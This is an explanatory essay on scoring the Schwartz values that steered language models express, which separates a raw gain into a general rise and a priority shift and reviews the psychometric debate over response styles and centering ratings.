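# Correcting for response style when scoring the values expressed in language model outputs

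## Values, steering and response style

Language models express values when they give advice, answer questions and write stories. Their text may favor caution over adventure, for example, or loyalty over success. Researchers measure these values with questionnaires that psychologists built for people, with software that labels values in text, and with tests in which the model picks between answers. They can also change the values a model expresses while it is running, which is called steering. A typical steering experiment targets one value, such as benevolence, and then checks whether the model's score on that value went up. The score usually does go up, but it is harder to tell why. The model may now rank benevolence above other values, or it may just answer and write in a way that raises its scores on many different values.

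In an experiment in *Value Portrait* (2025), researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4o, "You value Benevolence", and gave it a definition of the value. GPT-4o then read real questions from users, each with a short reply, and rated how similar each reply was to its own thoughts. A reply counts toward a value if people who hold that value strongly tend to agree with the reply. The benevolence score rose by 0.11, less than the scores for five other values, including security (1.08), self-direction (0.44) and conformity (0.41).

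This may be partly because benevolence had little room to rise, since unsteered GPT-4o already scored higher on it than on any other value. But the pattern goes beyond benevolence. When the researchers ran the same test with a prompt for each of ten values, the targeted value rose the most in only four cases. Security rose under eight of the ten prompts, including the one for power. So a higher score on one value is weak evidence of value priority, meaning that value's importance relative to the others. Judging priority requires the whole profile, the model's scores on all the values.

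### Ten values on a circle

The ten values come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. His theory is the most widely used in research on the values of language models, according to the review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025). In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (2003), Schwartz defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. He derived the ten from three things every human group has to deal with: individuals' biological needs, coordination between people, and the group's survival.

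The table lists them in their order on the circle, where the last is next to the first. The right-hand column gives the changes that the benevolence prompt produced in GPT-4o.

| Value | Central goal | Change in GPT-4o's score |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | −0.27 |
| Achievement | Success by the standards of one's society | −0.26 |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | −0.04 |
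| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | −0.36 |
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | +0.44 |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | +0.24 |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to | +0.11 |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | +0.21 |
| Conformity | Restraint from upsetting others or breaking norms | +0.41 |
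| Security | Safety and stability of self, relationships and society | +1.08 |

Values close together on the circle reflect similar motives, and values far apart conflict. Someone who pursues achievement will often also gain power, so those two are neighbors. The same person will have less time for friends who need help, so achievement lies across the circle from benevolence. Schwartz summarizes the circle with two axes. On one, self-enhancement (power and achievement) opposes self-transcendence (universalism and benevolence). On the other, openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) opposes conservation (security, conformity and tradition). Hedonism belongs partly to openness to change and partly to self-enhancement. He found this structure in samples from 67 countries.

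The lines between neighboring values are somewhat arbitrary, and Schwartz has compared the circle to the continuum of colors. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) divides the same circle into 19 narrower values, and some research on language models uses that version.

A real change of priorities should therefore also move some values that the steering didn't target. If benevolence becomes a higher priority for a model, universalism and tradition should rise somewhat and achievement should fall somewhat. The GPT-4o results partly fit this pattern, since the six values from self-direction round the circle to security all rose and the four from power to stimulation all fell. But the circle doesn't explain why security rose most, when it is three steps from benevolence and benevolence itself barely moved.

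The theory also contains a claim about how values work, and most of the methods for correcting value scores rest on it. Almost any action serves some values at the expense of others. Schwartz's example is going to church, which may express tradition, conformity, security and benevolence but costs something in hedonism, self-direction and stimulation. What guides the action, on his account, is the trade-off, and therefore the relative importance of the values involved. Take someone who rates both benevolence and achievement at 6 out of 6, and someone else who rates both at 4. A friend needs help the night before an exam. The two people face the same tie, and the higher ratings of the first do nothing to break it. (Whether those higher ratings mean something else about a person is a separate dispute among psychologists.)

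### The two standard questionnaires

The Schwartz Value Survey is the older and more abstract of the two. Respondents rate 56 or 57 specific values, each listed with a short gloss, as guiding principles in their life. One item reads "PLEASURE (gratification of desires)". *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?* (Borg and Bardi, 2016) describes the scale as running from 0 ("not important") to 7 ("of extreme importance"), with an extra option of −1 for anything "opposed to my values". The score on each of the ten values is the average rating of its items.

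Schwartz designed the Portrait Values Questionnaire to measure the same ten values in people with little schooling. Respondents read short descriptions of a person and rate how much that person is like them, on a six-point scale from "not like me at all" (1) to "very much like me" (6). The questionnaire never uses the word "value". The 40-item and 57-item versions are common in work on language models. The European Social Survey has carried a short version since its first round and recently moved to 20 simpler items. *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes* (Sommer, Dorer and colleagues, 2025) lists "It is important to this person to help the people close to them" as one of the benevolence items.

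Neither format forces respondents to choose between values. A respondent can rate all ten at the top of the scale, and some people nearly do.

### Steering by prompt and by vector

The simplest way to steer is to write the value into the prompt. Abbo and Belpaeme (2025), in *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models*, had an open model continue 1,000 everyday dialogues. The baseline prompt was "Generate a short response." The steered prompt asked for a short response "that aligns with the value" and named one of ten values. A classifier judged whether each response expressed the named value, and the researchers converted the counts into a score between 0 and 1. Benevolence rose from 0.61 to 0.80, and the other nine values also rose when they were the target. However, Abbo and Belpaeme scored each value only when it was the target, so the gains would look the same if every prompt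 had made the model write more about all ten values.

Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Steering Geometry* that researchers have mostly validated steering on the steered behavior alone. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tracked 17 values in *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?* and found that prompts assigning the model a role changed 14.6 of them on average in the small model Gemma-2B-IT and 7.7 in Llama3-8B-IT. Those prompts described a whole person, with a job and a personality type, so they are probably less precise than a prompt about one value.

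The other way to steer a model is to leave the prompt unchanged and edit the model's internal activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2025) collected many responses and had another model sort them into those that expressed a given value and those that didn't. They averaged the activations in each group and subtracted the second average from the first. The result is a vector v that should point in the direction of "expresses this value". During generation, they added it to the activation h at one layer, at every token, so that h became h + αv, where α sets the strength. A larger α gave higher value scores but also damaged the model's general knowledge, so they kept α below the point where the score on a standard knowledge test dropped by 5 points.

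A vector built this way picks up everything that differs between the two sets of responses. If the responses that express benevolence are also warmer, use more moral vocabulary, or follow instructions more closely, the vector will carry some of that too. For example, Mittal, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *VIAS*, built vectors for 21 workplace values by contrasting responses that followed all the values relevant to a situation with responses that violated them. The vectors for different values were nearly identical, with cosine similarities of 0.91 to 0.94 (1 means the same direction). They concluded that the shared component was a general signal of compliance.

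### Three ways to score the result

In self-report, the steered model fills in a questionnaire. Han and colleagues used the Portrait Values Questionnaire and found that steering raised scores by an average of 1.86 or 2.44 points across the ten values, depending on the kind of vector. These are large shifts, because the six-point scale spans only five points from lowest to highest.

The second way is to let the model write freely and then score the text with a classifier or a judge model. Abbo and Belpaeme used a classifier that marks a sentence as aligned with a value, neutral or opposed. A judge model is a language model instructed to rate the text. Han and colleagues used GPT-4o this way to rate free-form answers from 0 to 10.

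The third method is to give the model choices, which differ a lot in what they can reveal. Abootorabi and colleagues offered the model two answers to a question, one expressing the target value and one neutral, and measured how often it picked the first. A model that had merely shifted toward value-laden wording of any kind would pass this test, because only one answer contains such wording. Han and colleagues also wrote dilemmas in which two values conflict directly, which comes closer to testing which value the model prioritizes.

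### Response styles

Schwartz noticed early on that people use his rating scales differently. Some rate nearly everything as highly important, others stay around the middle, and others single out a few values. Psychologists call this a response style, meaning a tendency to answer in a certain way whatever the question's content. Three response styles come up repeatedly in work on language models.

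Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. An acquiescent respondent will agree both that rules matter at all times and that rules are there to be broken. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate by the survey researcher Jon Krosnick that the effect in human surveys is around 10%. On a values questionnaire where every item describes something a person cares about, acquiescence raises all ten scores, including those for values on opposite sides of the circle.

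Extreme responding is a preference for the ends of the scale. A person with this style answers 1 or 6 where someone with the same opinions answers 2 or 5. This may stretch the distances between the person's value scores without changing their average. Language models seem to give fewer extreme answers than people do. In *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), 27% of human answers were at an extreme, compared with 2.4% of answers from gpt-5.4-mini.

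Social desirability is the tendency to present oneself as having the qualities that one's society admires, as when someone who never recycles rates nature as very important. Schwartz cites evidence from Finland and Israel that it does not distort people's reports of their values, but it may distort models' answers. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) had models simulate respondents to a 2020 American election survey. The smallest model, Llama-8B, concentrated its answers on a single desirable option, while real people's answers were more spread out. The 70B version instead favored both extremes over the moderate answer. Models also agree closely about what is desirable. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated 100 personality statements for desirability, and their average ratings correlated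 at 0.993.

Social desirability is the most troublesome of the three for studying benevolence. Acquiescence raises the scores for all values, so it shows up in the profile's average. Social desirability mainly raises the scores for values that sound good, which makes the profile look just like a sincere preference for kindness.

### From a person's ratings to a model's text

A steered model that uses more value-laden language resembles a person who rates everything as important. Suppose someone asks for advice about a sick parent. Before steering, the model suggests a schedule of visits. After steering toward benevolence, it adds that family comes first, that the parent deserves to feel safe, and that these duties have always held people together. The scores for benevolence, security and tradition all go up. The whole profile has risen, and it's unclear whether the order of the values has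 changed.

The comparison with people has limits, because response style in people is mainly a problem when comparing different individuals, who may use the scale differently. A steering experiment compares a model with itself, so any habits it had before steering are present in both conditions and should mostly cancel out. The remaining problem is response style that steering creates or strengthens, which a questionnaire given to the unsteered model cannot detect.

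The other difference is that people fill in a questionnaire themselves, while a model's free text is scored by a separate judge, which has its own biases. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026) reports that models asked to name the main Schwartz value in a text each favor certain labels and tend to confuse particular values. A constant bias would matter less if the text stayed the same, but steered text may contain more of the phrases that the judge tends to over-label.

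The scores then depend heavily on how strictly the judge's instructions define each value. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) allows its judge to label benevolence only when the advice clearly puts the welfare of a specific close person first. The paper refined its definitions by repeatedly calibrating the judge against human annotators, reaching a Cohen's kappa of about 0.6, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The advice about the sick parent would count as benevolence under this definition. Whether the remarks about safety and old duties also count as security and tradition depends on how those two values are defined, so a lenient judge could report a rise in three values where a strict one reports a rise in one.

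## How a rise in a value score divides into two parts

Suppose a judge model scores a model's text on several values, once without steering and once with it. Write x(c, v) for the score of value v in condition c, and m(c) for the average of all the scores in that condition. Any score equals the profile's average plus the score's distance from that average, so a change in a score splits the same way. For the target value t:

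x(steered, t) − x(unsteered, t) = [m(steered) − m(unsteered)] + [(x(steered, t) − m(steered)) − (x(unsteered, t) − m(unsteered))]

The left side is the raw gain. The first bracket is the general rise, or how far the whole profile moved. The second bracket is the priority shift, or how much the target's distance from the average changed. The averages on the right cancel, so the equation holds for any set of numbers.

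### A four-value example

In this example, a judge scores text from 0 to 10 on four values. The table shows one unsteered profile and three profiles that steering toward benevolence might produce.

| | Benevolence | Power | Security | Stimulation | Average | Raw gain | General rise | Priority shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3.5 | | | |
| Outcome A | 7 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5.5 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
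| Outcome B | 7 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3.5 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Outcome C | 8 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The benevolence column alone doesn't distinguish A from B. In A, every score rose by 2, so benevolence still leads security by one point. In B, the average did not change, but the lead grew from one point to three. If Schwartz is right that trade-offs between values guide action, only B gives a reason to expect different decisions when benevolence and security conflict.

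C has the largest raw gain but a smaller priority shift than B. A researcher who compared steering methods by raw gain would pick the one that produced C, even if the aim was to change the model's priorities.

The priority shift also equals (K − 1)/K times the difference between the target's gain and the average gain of the other values, where K is the number of values in the profile. In C, benevolence gained 3 and the other three values gained 1 each, so the difference is 2 and the priority shift is three quarters of that, or 1.5. With ten values the factor is nine tenths, so it matters little whether a researcher reports the priority shift or the difference.

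Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) use a measure similar to this difference in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*. A judge sees a steered and an unsteered response to the same question and picks the one that emphasizes a given value more. Their "net steering effect" is how often the steered response wins on the target value, minus how often it wins on the off-target values. They interpret a result near zero as a sign that steering raises all values equally.

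That interpretation doesn't always hold, because the net effect is also near zero when steering does almost nothing. With ordinary steering vectors added to a small Llama model, the steered response won 55.2% of the time on the target value and 49.4% on the other values. An unchanged response would win 50% of the time. The net effect was small, at about 6 points, because steering barely moved the target or the other values.

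The general rise and the priority shift are therefore worth reporting separately. *Value Portrait* subtracts the average of all the model's answers from each score, so the 0.11 rise in GPT-4o's benevolence score is already close to a priority shift. The priority of benevolence hardly changed, but the published changes don't show whether GPT-4o also began to rate every reply as more like its own thoughts. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), a study of how talking to language models shifts people's values, covers both parts in one of its analyses. It subtracts each person's mean rating, then repeats the analysis with the uncentered scores and with the means themselves.

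### Is the general rise just style?

Dividing a rise this way doesn't by itself show that the general rise is "style" and the priority shift is "real". Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) come close to treating them that way in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, where they write that centering captures relative shifts "rather than stylistic bias". They gave ten models dilemmas in which two values conflict, and then urgent versions that demanded an immediate choice and forbade compromise. They centered the scores by measuring each value's change relative to the average of all ten values, which is the priority shift. On this measure, security rose under pressure in all ten models, by an average of 0.58 on a six-point scale, and hedonism fell in all ten, by an average of 0.47.

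The arithmetic doesn't support that label by itself. It needs two further assumptions: that style moves every value by the same amount, and that a real change of priorities leaves the average alone. Outcome C shows what happens when either one fails, because at least three different stories lead to the same four scores:

- The model writes in a more value-laden way, which adds 1.5 points to every score. It also gives benevolence more priority, which adds another 1.5 to benevolence and takes 0.5 from each of the others. Here the label is right.
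- The value-laden writing adds only 1 point to every score, and benevolence gains 2 more points without any other value losing. Now the real change is 2, but the formula reports a priority shift of 1.5. The missing half point is in the general rise, because benevolence is one of the four values in the average and pulls it up.
- Steering only makes the text warmer. The judge gives warm text 3 more points for benevolence and 1 more for everything else. The model's priorities haven't changed at all, and the formula still reports a priority shift of 1.5.

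The third explanation is more worrying for benevolence because kindness and a warm tone are easy to confuse, and no calculation on these four scores can rule it out.

The problem in the second story gets smaller as the number of values grows. When only the target value rises, the average rises by a quarter of that gain in a profile of four values, a tenth in a profile of ten, and a nineteenth with Schwartz's 19 values.

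Pan and colleagues published scores that show this effect clearly. They asked a model 20 questions about climate, either neutrally or with a persona representing one of four values, such as an environmental justice advocate. A judge scored every response from 0 to 10 on all four values. The first two columns of numbers below come from their results, and the other two follow from the identity.

| Persona's value | Raw gain | Average change in the other three values | General rise | Priority shift |
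|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific accuracy | 0.65 | −0.13 | 0.06 | 0.59 |
| Technology and economics | 2.55 | −0.58 | 0.20 | 2.35 |
| Social justice | 2.80 | −0.08 | 0.64 | 2.16 |
| Future generations | 2.80 | −0.47 | 0.35 | 2.45 |

Most of each raw gain is priority shift, so these personas worked much more like outcome B than outcome A. The general rise is positive in all four rows, but it comes entirely from the target's own gain, since the other three values fell on average under every persona. Reading the rise as style would wrongly suggest that each persona made the model a little more value-laden overall. The exact figures are rough with only 20 questions, but the example shows why it helps to look at the off-target values before interpreting a general rise.

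### How Abbo and Belpaeme score a prompt

This analysis requires scores on the off-target values, which many experiments don't collect. Abbo and Belpaeme's prompt-steering experiment is a good example to work through because they published every count behind their scores.

For each of the 1,000 dialogues, the classifier first read the last two turns and recorded which of the ten values were present. A value counted as present only if the text was aligned with it, so neutral text and text that opposed the value both counted as absent. The model then wrote a reply, and the classifier read the last turn of the dialogue together with the reply. Each dialogue therefore falls into one of four groups for each value. These are the counts for self-direction:

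| Group | Value before the reply | Value after the reply | Weight | Baseline prompt | Prompt naming self-direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains | Absent | Present | 1 | 175 | 550 |
| Retained | Present | Present | 1 | 192 | 292 |
| Losses | Present | Absent | −1 | 118 | 18 |
| Neutrals | Absent | Absent | −0.5 | 515 | 140 |

Neutrals carry a smaller penalty than losses because some values have no natural place in a short exchange. The weighted sum of the counts is −8.5 for the baseline prompt and 754 for the steered one.

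The last step puts this total on a scale from 0 to 1. The best possible total is 1,000, when the value is present after every reply. The worst possible total depends on how many dialogues contained the value at the start. Self-direction was present in 310 and absent in 690, so its worst total is −310 − 345 = −655. The baseline score is the baseline total's distance from the worst total divided by the whole range, which is (−8.5 + 655)/1,655, or 0.39. The same calculation gives 0.85 for the steered prompt.

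The formula looks more complicated than it is. Retained dialogues and losses together make up the dialogues that had the value at the start, and gains and neutrals make up the rest. Substituting this into the formula reduces the score to:

(2 × retained + 1.5 × gains) / (2 × initially present + 1.5 × initially absent)

So the score is the weighted share of conversations in which the classifier finds the value after the reply. The weights have little effect on the score here. For self-direction, the unweighted shares are 37% and 84%, close to the scores of 0.39 and 0.85.

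The average over all ten values rose from 0.57 to 0.83. Self-direction improved the most, and conformity improved the least, from 0.44 to 0.54.

### Why this score can't separate A from B

The difference of 0.26 between 0.57 and 0.83 is the average raw gain on the targeted value, not a general rise across all ten values. The 0.57 is the average of a single profile, because the baseline prompt names no value and the same replies can be scored on all ten. The 0.83 averages the benevolence score under the benevolence prompt, the security score under the security prompt, and so on through ten different conditions.

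Finding the general rise for the benevolence prompt requires the other nine scores under that prompt, and Abbo and Belpaeme don't report any of them. An experimenter could repeat the four-value example with one prompt for each value, and score each value only under its own prompt. They would record a gain of 2 for all four values whether each prompt worked like outcome A, raising all four scores by 2, or like outcome B, raising its target by 2 and lowering the other three by a total of 2.

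The published counts give some reason to take the first scenario seriously. The classifier found an average of 4.0 of the ten values in each dialogue before the model replied, and 5.5 after it replied to the baseline prompt. All ten values became more common, including pairs that Schwartz places on opposite sides of the circle, such as power and universalism. This may be partly because the model's replies were longer than the turns they replaced. Whatever the cause, values can rise together in this setup without anyone asking for them.

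Under the steered prompts, the shares for the ten targets add up to 8.2. A model that ignored which value the prompt named, and wrote the same value-laden reply every time, could therefore have earned exactly the published scores if the classifier found about eight values in each reply. That is an extreme case, and it would be odd if the word "tradition" had no effect of its own. Still, the name of a value can matter less than one would expect. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024) added the names of values to items from the Portrait Values Questionnaire and found that unrelated names influenced the models' answers more than the relevant name did. (Prompts that name something irrelevant on purpose are a useful control for the same reason.)

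Getting the missing scores would not have taken much more work, because the ten steered replies for each dialogue already existed and the classifier only had to score each one for the other nine values. Abbo and Belpaeme suggest studying how one value's prompt affects the others in future work. Some newer projects collect full profiles from the start. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) has a judge rate every response on all 19 of Schwartz's narrower values, and Abootorabi and colleagues tested each of 20 steering directions on all 20 values.

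### How far to trust the classifier

The classifier also adds uncertainty. When Abbo and Belpaeme validated it, its average F1 score was 0.66. F1 combines the share of the classifier's labels that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and a perfect classifier scores 1. Scores ranged from 0.50 for self-direction to 0.81 for conformity, which are also the values with the largest and smallest gains, respectively. Lower F1 scores don't go with larger gains among the other eight values, so this may be a coincidence, but the 0.46 rise in self-direction deserves less confidence than its size suggests.

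The validation used held-out examples from the *ValueNet* dataset (Qiu, Zhao and colleagues, 2021), which contains 21,374 descriptions of everyday situations, about 12 tokens long on average. The researchers found the descriptions by searching for keywords connected with each value, and crowd workers judged whether each situation was positive, negative or unrelated from the standpoint of that value. The workers agreed 65% of the time, and the researchers kept only the descriptions on which at least three of the four workers gave the same answer.

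This is quite different from scoring replies in a conversation. A classifier trained on texts full of value-related keywords has had little exposure to small talk, which may be why it finds more than half of the ten values in a typical exchange. ValueNet's labels are also open to dispute. *Value Portrait* asked people to rate how similar a sample of ValueNet texts were to their own thoughts, then compared the ratings with the values those people held. The values identified this way matched the original label for only 5% of the texts.

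Random errors by the classifier would mostly make the difference between the two prompts harder to detect. Over-labeling of moral-sounding text is worse, because a change of tone alone could then produce outcome A. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* tries to prevent one version of this by instructing the judge to rate only the recommendations, actions, trade-offs and reasoning in the text, and never to raise a score because the text mentions a value by name. This rule matters for prompts like Abbo and Belpaeme's, since a model given the word "benevolence" in its prompt may well repeat it.

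### What the score does establish

The experiment does show that, for all ten values, naming a value in the prompt makes this classifier find it more often. Without the baseline prompt, the universalism score of 0.93 would look like a large effect of steering, but the model already scored 0.81 with no value in the prompt.

Splitting the dialogues into four groups also shows changes that a single percentage would hide. Under the prompt for self-direction, the model both introduced the value more often and dropped it less often, with losses falling from 118 to 18. Some dialogues can count as retaining the value even if the model doesn't express it, because the classifier also reads the last turn of the original dialogue and may find the value there. But that turn is the same under both prompts, so it can't explain the difference between them.

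Abbo and Belpaeme present their score as a way to compare candidate prompts. If a designer wants a chatbot's replies to express benevolence and doesn't mind if they also express security and tradition, the raw gain is the right measure.

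## Is a person's average rating style or substance?

When a person rates values of every kind highly, most value researchers attribute this to that person's habits in using the rating scale, and they correct for it before analyzing the ratings. Others think that a person who rates all ten values highly may care more about values in general. If they are right, the standard correction removes real information about people, and it could be a mistake to dismiss a general rise in a model's scores as style.

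### Schwartz's two reasons for correcting

In his chapter for the European Social Survey, Schwartz gives two reasons for the correction. First, people use the scale differently. Second, trade-offs between values guide behavior, so researchers should measure "the relative importance of the ten values to an individual".

These reasons are independent. If high averages turned out to be sincere, the claim about scale use would be wrong, but the claim about trade-offs would still hold, because even a sincere high average doesn't help someone choose between the exam and the friend.

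According to Schwartz, the most common correction leaves the ratings unchanged and controls for each person's average rating in the statistical analysis. The alternative is to subtract that average from each rating. Neither method changes the spread of a person's ratings. Schwartz assumes that differences in spread reflect how sharply people distinguish among their values. He therefore treats the average as style and the spread as substance, although extreme responding can also widen the spread.

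Correcting for a person's average rating is now routine. GESIS, a German social science institute that documents the survey's value scale, recommends centered scores both for comparing people's priorities and for correlating values with other variables. Schwartz's manual for the 19-value questionnaire, *Coding and analyzing PVQ-RR data* (2016), recommends centering for some analyses and advises against it for others. Rudnev (2020), in *Caveats of Non-Ipsatization of Basic Values*, links the correction to the definition of values as things people rank by importance, and the journal version (2021) adds a simulation.

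### How agreement hides opposition

Response style also distorts the correlations between values. Suppose each rating is the sum of a sincere opinion and the person's tendency to agree, which adds the same amount to all of that person's ratings. If this tendency is uncorrelated with the opinions, it raises the covariance between any two items by its variance across people.

Two opposed values might have sincere ratings that each have a variance of 1 and correlate at −0.5. A tendency to agree, with a variance of 0.5, would raise their covariance to −0.5 + 0.5 = 0. For two compatible values that correlate at 0.5, the same tendency would raise the covariance to 1 and each variance to 1.5, so the correlation would rise to 0.67. A researcher would conclude that the opposed values are unrelated and that the compatible ones are more alike than they are.

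The best-known demonstration comes from research on the Big Five model of personality, which describes people by five traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness. Researchers test the model with factor analysis, which groups questionnaire items that vary together. Rammstedt, Goldberg and Borg showed in 2010 that the five expected groups did not appear among less educated Germans, and that subtracting each person's average rating from their answers restored them.

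Rammstedt's *Quality of survey responses* reports results for a ten-item questionnaire that measures agreeableness with two opposed items, "is generally trusting" and "tends to find fault with others". These should load on (correlate with) the same factor with opposite signs. Among the least educated respondents in a 2003/04 survey, they loaded on separate factors, at .88 and .86, as if trusting people were no less likely to find fault. After the correction, they loaded on one factor, at .81 and −.83.

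Rammstedt, Kemper and Borg (2013), in *Correcting Big Five Personality Measurements for Acquiescence*, repeated the analysis in 18 countries. The correction improved the match to the Big Five in all of them, but only ten passed a common threshold for a good match, up from one before the correction.

This evidence is strong because the questionnaire is balanced. Each trait has one item in each direction, so a person's average over all ten items contains little information about their personality. Someone who agrees that they are both outgoing and reserved probably tends to agree regardless of what an item says. The Schwartz questionnaires have no such pairs, so a high average could come from agreeing with everything or from caring about everything. The Big Five result therefore shows that acquiescence can seriously distort scores, but not that the average on a values questionnaire consists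 of acquiescence.

Acquiescence is somewhat related to values even when it is measured separately from the content of the statements. Rammstedt also reports a study of about 40,000 people in 22 countries that measured acquiescence with six pairs of opposed statements. In one pair, the first statement said that a country is better off with shared customs, and the second that it is better off with a variety of religions. Conservative respondents agreed more with both sides. Conservatism explained 4.5% of the differences in acquiescence between individuals, compared with 2.9% for education.

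### What centering removes

Borg and Bardi tested how centering affects value ratings in six samples. These were 327 psychology students in Britain, 69 other British students, 151 American adults, 75 students in Iran, a representative sample of 2,261 British residents, and the 2012 European Social Survey, with 54,673 adults in 29 countries.

They first compared each person's average rating with the first principal component of the ten value scores, which is the weighted sum that captures the most variation between people. The two were almost identical, with correlations from .978 to .995, because most of the values were positively correlated with each other. Between 76% and 100% of the correlations between pairs of values were positive, even though the theory says that many of the pairs conflict. When nearly all the scores rise together, the weights all have the same sign, and the weighted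 sum is close to a plain average.

Centering is a large correction because it removes almost exactly the first component, which accounted for 27% to 46% of the variation in the ratings. But the correlation doesn't show what the component means, since both acquiescence and sincere caring would produce it.

Strack and Dobewall (2012), in *The Value Structure in Socioeconomically Less Developed European Countries*, found something similar but called it acquiescence. They analyzed 98 national samples from the European Social Survey and estimated a component that counts equally toward all 21 items. It accounted for between 12% (Belgium in 2006) and 32% (Turkey in 2008) of the variance. In samples where it was larger, people differed less on the contrast between growth values, such as broad-mindedness, and protection values, such as preserving one's image (r = −.71). Their model can't establish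 that the component is acquiescence, because a person who cares about everything would also score high on it.

### A cleaner circle is weak evidence

A common argument for centering is that it makes Schwartz's circle easier to see. Borg and Bardi tested this with multidimensional scaling, which plots the values as points on a map, with highly correlated values close together. Stress measures how badly the map fits the correlations, and 0 is a perfect fit.

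When Borg and Bardi forced the ten points onto a perfect circle, centered ratings fitted better than uncentered ones in all six samples. In the largest, centering reduced Stress, a measure of misfit, from .101 to .045. When they let the points go wherever they fitted best, uncentered ratings did slightly better in all six. Stress was .038 uncentered and .039 centered in the largest sample, and .078 and .128 among the psychology students. Centering made the map more circular but not more accurate. Borg and Bardi had reasoned that centering should lower Stress if it removes irrelevant variation, but it did so only when they imposed the circle in advance.

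Hoessler (2008), in *Social Behavior Inventory*, studied a questionnaire on social behavior whose scales should also form a circle. She found no general factor, meaning no shared component that raised all the answers together, but centering still improved the circle. If centering can do that when there is no general response style to remove, then the improvement in value data doesn't prove that a style was there.

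Hoessler also describes a questionnaire on which a person's average clearly reflects more than rating style. It asks people how much various problems with other people distress them. Earlier research found that the general factor tracks overall distress and that people with higher averages tend to be less emotionally stable (r = −.55). A therapist who centered the scores would lose information about overall distress, which therapy is supposed to reduce.

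Researchers don't need to remove the average to find the circle. Borg and Bardi also used unfolding, which maps people and values together, placing each person close to the values they rate highly. Uncentered ratings needed three dimensions. The values lay almost flat on a plane, in roughly the order that Schwartz predicted, and a person's distance from the plane correlated with their average rating at −.76 to −.87. A researcher could therefore report both relative priorities and overall level from the same data.

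### Value-guidedness

Borg and Bardi think a person's average rating is partly substance. They call this part value-guidedness, the extent to which values guide a person at all. The question asks about values as guiding principles, so people who give every value a low rating may not care much about values in that role. Borg and Bardi predicted that more value-guided people would have a stronger sense of meaning in life and therefore report higher well-being.

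They tested the prediction in the European sample, whose members answered questions about well-being, religion and social life. The table shows how these answers correlated with people's average rating and with two of the ten values, before and after centering.

| Question | Average rating | Benevolence, raw | Benevolence, centered | Tradition, raw | Tradition, centered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
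| Sense of direction in life | .22 | .19 | .04 | .06 | −.07 |
| Optimistic about the future | .21 | .15 | −.01 | .02 | −.11 |
| Positive about oneself | .24 | .17 | −.02 | .04 | −.12 |
| Energy in the past week | .17 | .10 | −.04 | −.01 | −.13 |
| General health | .14 | .08 | −.03 | −.10 | −.22 |
| Meeting friends and relatives | .09 | .11 | .06 | −.07 | −.14 |
| How religious | .11 | .09 | .02 | .33 | .30 |
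| Attending religious services | .07 | .03 | −.02 | .27 | .26 |

A person's average rating predicted all five well-being answers. Benevolence also predicted all five, but only before centering, which reduced its correlation with a sense of direction from .19 to .04. That correlation had mostly reflected a tendency to rate everything highly. Centering hardly changed the link between tradition and religion, because that link depends on tradition in particular.

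These effects are small. A correlation of .22 means that the average explains about 5% of the differences in people's sense of direction. Self-direction alone correlated about as strongly (.23), and about half of that correlation remained after centering (.11), so some of what the average predicts may come from that one value. *Value fulfillment and well-being* (Hanel et al., 2023) describes the reported links between the importance of values and well-being as typically weak and inconsistent.

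Response style could also explain the results in the table. In *Controlling for Response Biases in Self-Report Scales*, Kreitchmann, Abad and colleagues (2019) warn that response styles can inflate correlations between rating scales while weakening the prediction of outcomes that don't come from rating scales. Every answer in the table comes from the same survey as the value ratings, so people who answer everything positively would appear both value-guided and happy.

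A tendency to agree with statements probably doesn't fully explain the correlations. The questions about optimism and feeling positive used a scale from "disagree" to "agree", but the question about direction ran from "not at all" to "completely", and its correlation with the average was just as high. A broader habit of describing oneself positively could still explain all three. The weaker correlations for religion and social life don't settle whether the average reflects style or substance. Borg and Bardi expected them because value-guidedness should matter less for specific activities, but a question about how often someone attends services also leaves less room for a positive answering style.

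The evidence for relative priorities is firmer. Schwartz cites studies that connect them to voting, choice of medical specialty, and cooperation. In Borg and Bardi's data, the closest measure of behavior is how often people said they attended services or met friends, and the average did little to predict it. Value-guidedness remains a reasonable hypothesis, but nobody has tested it properly with these data. Borg and Bardi, who are also cautious about it, call it premature to discard the average routinely and leave open whether researchers should center scores.

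### When style and personality overlap

Some psychologists doubt that style and substance are separate. He and Van de Vijver (2015), in *Self-presentation styles in self-reports*, followed a representative Dutch sample over five years. They extracted a general factor from measures of response style, another from a personality questionnaire and a third from value ratings. All three loaded positively on a single factor, which they interpret as a person's way of presenting themselves. Its effect on the relationships between other variables was small, and they advise against correcting scores for response style. Their earlier paper, *A general response style factor*, describes such a factor as a "communication filter" that affects how people report on themselves.

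The overlap could mean that response style is part of someone's character, or that response style affects personality and value scores more than psychologists would like. Their 2015 style factor also combined extreme, midpoint and socially desirable answers but left out acquiescence, the style that centering targets most directly. Their advice therefore carries less weight for centering.

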